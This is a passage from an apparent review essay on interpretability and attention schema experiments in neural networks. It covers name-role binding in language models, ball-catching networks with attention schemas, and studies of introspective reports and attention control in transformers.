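Another experiment by Qin and colleagues shows how names fit into this structure. They recorded the network's states for a second family, in which Daisy has daughter Eve and Eve has daughter Fiona, and put Eve's state in place of Beth's first mention in the original family. The network then answered that Eve's mother was Alice and her daughter was Carol, so Eve had taken over Beth's role. If the network had labelled Eve with the fact "has mother Daisy", that fact should have moved with the state. Further tests showed that word order alone could not explain the result.

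The name and the role seem to combine by simple addition:

state for Beth ≈ code for the name "Beth" + code for the middle role

Qin and colleagues calculated the difference between the states for the same name in two roles. Adding this difference to the state for Alice and subtracting it from the state for Carol made most networks answer as if the two had swapped places. The difference came from prompts about other people, so the codes for roles must be largely independent of the names.

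To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a network therefore has to find Beth's role from her name, follow the link to her mother's role, and find the name attached to that role. Transformer attention uses keys to find information and values to supply it, so Qin and colleagues reasoned that the first step needs keys that carry names and the last step needs values that do. They removed name information from the keys and values one after another, replacing each with its average over prompts with different names. Gemma 3 27B's performance did not begin to fall noticeably until only about 200 keys and values, roughly 1% of the total, still carried name information.

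They then replaced the values that supplied Alice's name with the corresponding ones for Daisy. When asked for Beth's mother, the network now answered "Daisy". When asked for Alice's daughter, it still answered "Beth", because it uses Alice's name in that question only to find her role, and the edit did not change the keys for this. No consistent family tree could produce both answers. Nobody could have predicted this pair of answers from the network's normal behaviour, so it is strong evidence for the proposed mechanism.

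The 1% is sufficient for the task but probably not necessary, because at some points in the procedure the removed keys and values could also support correct answers by themselves. The form of the question also mattered. For yes-or-no questions, the network needed names in 143 keys but only 16 values, presumably because it can compare two roles without retrieving a name.

### Links, locations and predicted visits

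Recombining the states resembles a transition revaluation test carried out inside the network. Qin and colleagues change the first link after the network has processed Carol, and find that her stored state is mostly not out of date. But this doesn't rule out a successor representation, because a successor representation contains different information from a precomputed location.

A successor representation stores how often the learner expects to visit each state, which depends on the learner's own choices, while a map of links records only which states are connected. The family-tree experiment involves no visits, and no choice is more frequent than another, so the network has no visit frequencies to learn. The experiment also has no rewards, so there is no reward change to compare with the change in links.

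The two also differ in direction. A successor representation of an early state stores what will follow it. A language model computes its state for "Alice" before it has read about Beth or Carol, so that state can't contain a prediction about either of them. In the location account, the later entity's state depends on what came before. That is more like the memory network of Giallanza and colleagues, in which each memory carries a trace of earlier states.

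Long walks like those Demircan and colleagues used would allow a proper test, because each place comes up many times and the network can use what followed earlier mentions to form a prediction at a later one. Researchers could have a walk take one route much more often than another, to see whether the network's internal code reflects how often each route is taken or only which places are connected. They could then add a few short trips that start halfway along the route and end somewhere new, and ask the network where a trip from the beginning will end. If it gave the old destination, they could replace its internal states for the first place with those from a walk that had always ended at the new one. A switch to the new destination would show that the network had been relying on an outdated stored prediction.

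## Can a network represent its own attention?

A network that can predict where a route leads has some representation of its surroundings. It need not also represent its own attention, because attending does not require a model of attention. The convolutional networks of Srivastava and colleagues, for example, prioritised a cued location, although their training did not require them to keep track of which location they were prioritising.

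### Attention schema theory

Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, argues that the brain keeps track of its own attention, much as it keeps track of the body. To control an arm, the brain needs a model of where the arm is and how it will respond to a command. Researchers call this model the body schema. In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) propose that the brain controls attention with a similar model, the attention schema. It is a constantly updated set of information about what attention is generally like, where it is now, and what it will probably do next.

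The attention schema describes attention itself. When someone looks at an apple, the visual system models the apple's shape and colour, while the attention schema models the act of attending to it. *Illusionism Big and Small* adds that the schema is not an explicit thought, so a person can have one without ever thinking about her attention.

The schema is also simplified and can be wrong. The body schema leaves out muscles and tendons, and it can still include an arm after an amputation, which people experience as a phantom limb. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, use the same idea to explain how awareness can differ from attention. On their account, people are aware of whatever the schema represents them as attending to. If so, people should have trouble controlling attention to things they are unaware of. Wilterson and Graziano cite experiments in which a stimulus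 that people did not consciously see still attracted their attention, but they could not deliberately sustain or suppress that attention.

The theory's bolder claim is that people believe they have a nonphysical inner experience because the schema leaves out neurons when it describes attention. Wilterson and Graziano answer "yes and no" to the question of whether their own network is conscious. The network has a simple version of the information that, in their view, leads people to believe in subjective experience. Someone who rejects this view has no reason to infer experience from a schema. The experiments on networks mostly test whether a schema is useful, and it could be useful even if the theory is wrong about consciousness.

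### Catching a ball

Wilterson and Graziano trained a network to play a catching game. A ball falls down a 10 × 10 grid of pixels in ten steps, first diagonally and then straight down, and the network moves a paddle along the bottom row. The ball is a black pixel, and every other pixel above the paddle's row has a 50% chance of being black at each step, except inside a 3 × 3 window that has no noise. The ball is very hard to see outside this window, which is the network's attention. The window starts on the ball, and the network has to move it one cell at a time to keep it there.

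The schema was a second grid, empty except for a black square that showed the window's current position. The network gained half a point for each step the ball was in the window and lost half a point for each step it wasn't. It also gained two points for catching the ball and lost two for missing it.

After 150,000 games, networks with a schema scored about 3.5 out of 5 for tracking, which means the ball was in the window for about 8.5 of the ten steps. They scored about 0.8 for catching, equivalent to catching 70% of the balls. Both scores fell sharply when the researchers blanked out a trained network's schema. That drop is weak evidence by itself, because a network that has learned to use an input will usually do badly without it. But networks trained without a schema from the start reached only about 0.4 for tracking, or 5.4 steps out of ten.

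The designers partly built in this result by giving the network an exact copy of the window's position, so the experiment could not show that a network would develop a schema by itself. Wilterson and Graziano reject the stronger criticism that a network without the schema lacked the information it needed. The window is visible in the main grid as a noise-free patch, so the network could in principle have found it there.

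Finding the window is difficult, though. A window with the ball in it has exactly one black pixel. A random 3 × 3 patch has at most one about 2% of the time (10 of the 512 possible patterns), and the grid has 64 overlapping patches, so a typical frame contains about one false match. The network could have used its record of the game's earlier frames to rule out false matches, but that would be hard for a network with three layers of 200 units. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger network or more training might have been enough.

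The network also had no direct record of its own moves, since its only inputs were pixels and rewards. With such a record, it could have calculated the window's position by adding up its moves from the start of the game. Giving it the record without the second grid would have tested whether it could build a schema on its own.

### A square with no fixed purpose

Piefke, Doerig and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024). They kept the second grid but let the network move its square independently of the window. The square started each game at the window's position, and the network received no reward for where it moved the square. To make learning easier, they restricted both the window and the square to moving straight down or diagonally down. This network had no record of earlier frames.

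The table converts the published scores for 50% noise into steps and catches.

| Second grid | Steps with the ball in the window (out of 8) | Balls caught |
|---|---|---|
| Square moved freely by the network | 7.7 | 93% |
| Square always copies the window | 7.7 | 94% |
| Square moves at random after normal training | 4.9 | 49% |
| No square during training | 3.6 | 29% |

The free square was as useful as an exact copy, even though it was often in a different column from the window. Without any square, the network did no better than chance, which is about 30% because the paddle covers three of the ten columns.

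To find out whether the square had become a schema, Piefke and colleagues trained a separate network to infer the window's position from the square alone. It was right 61% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing among the 64 possible positions. A square that moved at random is a fairer baseline. It still gave 40% accuracy, because the square and the window start together and both move down one row per step. The learned movements therefore added about 21 percentage points. The square also supplied information that was hard to get from the main grid, as accuracy rose from 60% with the main grid alone to 81% with both.

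Piefke and colleagues then trained networks at five noise levels. Making the square move at random did the most damage at 50% noise, where the square was also most informative about the window. At 100% noise, everything outside the window is black, so the window is obvious. With no noise, nothing marks the window, but the ball is in plain view and a trained network will normally have its window around it. The window is hardest to locate at intermediate noise levels. The calculation above gives about 19 false matches per frame at 25% noise, one at 50% and almost none at 75%. Consistent with this, the main grid was least informative at 25%. The square was most useful at 50% rather than 25%, but they trained only one network per level, so the exact peaks may not mean much.

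This is good evidence that a network can learn to store something useful for controlling its attention, but it is less clear that the network stores a model of attention. Piefke and colleagues count the square as a schema if it contains information about the window's position, and it still did at 100% noise, where the network hardly needed it. The square might also represent the ball. The trained network kept the ball in its window on 97% of steps, so a square that indicated where the ball was heading would also reveal the window's position. The network had no memory of earlier frames, so using the square to store information about either the ball or the window could have helped it.

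Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by pushing the window off the ball mid-game. If the square represents attention, it should move towards the window, but if it represents the ball, it should stay on the ball's path.

### Judging another network's attention

Graziano's theory also suggests that someone who can model her own attention may be better at modelling other people's, and so at predicting what they will do. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this with networks that used transformer attention to classify pictures, for example as a golf ball or a garbage truck. Some networks had an extra module that learned to predict the network's own final attention weights. This prediction counted for 5% of the training objective and classification for 95%. The module could also switch off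 individual attention weights.

The researchers recorded the weights of one network, the sender, while it classified pictures, and made a scrambled copy of each recording. They then retrained the last layers of another network, the receiver, to tell real recordings from scrambled ones, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without a schema |
|---|---|---|
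| Sender with a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without a schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

On average, a schema in the sender raised accuracy by 22 percentage points and a schema in the receiver raised it by 6, so the schema mainly made networks easier to judge. Farrell and colleagues connect this with earlier work by Premakumar and colleagues, in which networks that learned to predict their own activity became simpler and more regular.

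However, the schema networks differed from the others in more than self-prediction. Only their recordings included weights that the module had switched off, and the resulting zeros may make scrambling easier to notice. Researchers could test this by keeping the switches but removing the training to predict attention.

In another experiment, two networks coloured the same picture over many turns. Their shared reward rose with each newly coloured pixel and fell when both chose the same pixel on the same turn, so each had to anticipate the other's choices. The average reward was 2.04 when both networks had a schema, 1.91 when one did and 1.76 when neither did. The average overlap was 54.5, 54.9 and 57.8 pixels, respectively.

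In the mixed teams, the network with the schema coloured few pixels while its partner coloured more and more. Farrell and colleagues interpret this as the partner learning to predict the schema network. But a network that colours few pixels is easy to avoid even without predicting its choices.

A schema adds parts to a network, so its benefits could come from the added complexity. Farrell and colleagues checked whether the schema also helped with tasks unrelated to judging attention. It made no significant difference to classifying pictures (p = 0.73) or to learning a second picture task after the first (p = 0.46). These results count against a general benefit from complexity, but the study did not compare networks of equal size on the attention task. A stricter control would use a module of the same size that learned to predict something else, such as the picture's brightness.

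Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, did find an improvement in image classification. Their module compresses the scores used to compute a transformer's attention weights into a small set of learned codes, reconstructs the scores from those codes, and adds the reconstructed scores to the originals. Here too, the designers supplied the schema. The improvement could also come from compression, which tends to remove noise whether or not the codes work as a model of attention.

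### Reports and control in language models

Because language models can answer questions about themselves, researchers could ask them what they are attending to, but a correct answer might not depend on the attention it describes. If a certain head usually gives a large weight to the most recent name, for example, a model could predict that weight from the text alone.

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, tested for this kind of guessing. They trained language models to report internal quantities, including the weight that a particular head gives to a particular token. After ordinary training, the reports matched the true weights well on new text. The researchers then replaced the weight with a different value while the model was running. For heads in later layers, the reports were mostly unrelated to the new value,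 so the models had been relying on other clues.

Training on replaced values as well largely fixed the problem. These networks could report both natural and altered weights, which is good evidence that the report depended on the weight itself. But this ability is closer to a gauge than to a schema. In Tang and colleagues' tests on individual neurons, it carried over to new positions in the text but not to neurons or layers missing from the training. The task also didn't require the networks to use the reported values to control anything. Because of attention sinks, even an accurate report of a transformer attention weight may reveal little about attention in the psychological sense.

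Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that behaviour alone can never establish strong claims about introspection. Tang and colleagues' results support their caution, because the two kinds of training produced similar reports on ordinary text and only an intervention clearly distinguished them.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, examines whether a model can control what it concentrates on. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence. They used a tool that lists the words an internal state makes the model more likely to say, now or later. "Orange" ranked first in several layers, though the model wrote only the sentence. Concepts appeared less often under an instruction to ignore them than under an instruction to think about them, but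 more often than with no instruction.

The experiment therefore measures control over which concepts are active, and other experiments in the paper measure whether the model can report those concepts, but none of them measures whether it can report its attention. The closest thing to evidence of a schema is that words such as "focused" and "thinking" appeared alongside the fruit, which might mean the model represented the act of concentrating as well as its object. But the prompt had told it to concentrate, so these words may just reflect the instruction.

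Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, had models declare which sections of a long document they needed, while separate software hid the rest. With this method, Gemma-4-31B attended to 45.8% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points. The declarations match what the model attends to because the software enforces them, so they are not evidence that the model can monitor its attention. The model only has to know which section is relevant to choose well.

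One of their examples even suggests that a schema was missing. Gemma had to label 50 hotel reviews, and it first labelled them all in a mode that hid the reviews, except for the ends of two that were visible in the question. A system with a good model of its own attention should have detected that the text was hidden. Gemma then went back and labelled each review with the text visible.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, including Graziano, studied recovery from distraction in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). They pushed Llama-3.3-70B off topic by adding an unrelated concept to its internal states, such as body positions when the question was about probability. In 3.8% of responses, the model interrupted itself, started again and gave a better answer. They compare this recovery with the way people redirect their attention after a distraction.

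The model probably doesn't need a schema to notice that it has gone off topic, because it can read what it has just written. An undisturbed model given an off-topic opening corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the disturbed model. The on-topic text already written explained only about half of the improvement in staying on topic afterwards, so something else seems to help too. The experiment did not test whether this other factor is a model of attention.

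### Telling a schema from a readout

Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, suggest using tasks like those of Momennejad and Eckstein to look for attention schemas in networks. They also suggest altering an internal state that seems to represent attention and checking whether the network's priorities and its reports both change. They call this a test for consciousness, though they don't claim that modelling one's own attention is enough for subjective experience.

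Their paper somewhat overstates the existing evidence. It cites four studies as showing that attention schemas improve cooperation, but the two ball-catching studies each used a single network, so they could not test cooperation.

The proposed intervention could also give a positive result in a network that has no schema. If the altered state is the network's attention itself, and the network has an accurate readout of it, both its priorities and its reports would change, as the test requires. A schema is a separate state that the network uses to determine where attention should go next. Altering the schema should change the report immediately, but attention should change only when the network next shifts it.

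The same difference should be visible in behaviour, because a schema can be wrong and its errors should affect control. Suppose the places in a display are numbered from left to right, and a distraction has moved a network's attention from place 3 to place 5. If the network reports that it is still attending to place 3, and an instruction to shift two places to the right takes its attention to place 7, it is controlling attention with an outdated model. With an accurate readout, the network would have reported place 5 and could have corrected for the distraction. Researchers would need to measure attention separately from the report, for example by checking where the network detects faint targets best.

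A revaluation task could test whether the network predicts where its attention will move, as well as registering where it is now. In the ball-catching game, the researchers could make the attention window drift one cell to the left on every move, which would change how attention moves but not how the ball moves.

| | While the window drifts | First move after the drift stops |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the window's position and corrects errors | Keeps falling behind and catching up | Lands where intended |
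| Predicts how the window will move | Learns to aim one cell to the right | Lands one cell too far to the right |

The overshoot on the first move is the useful result because the window's position is available to both networks at that moment, and only the one relying on a prediction would be expected to miss.
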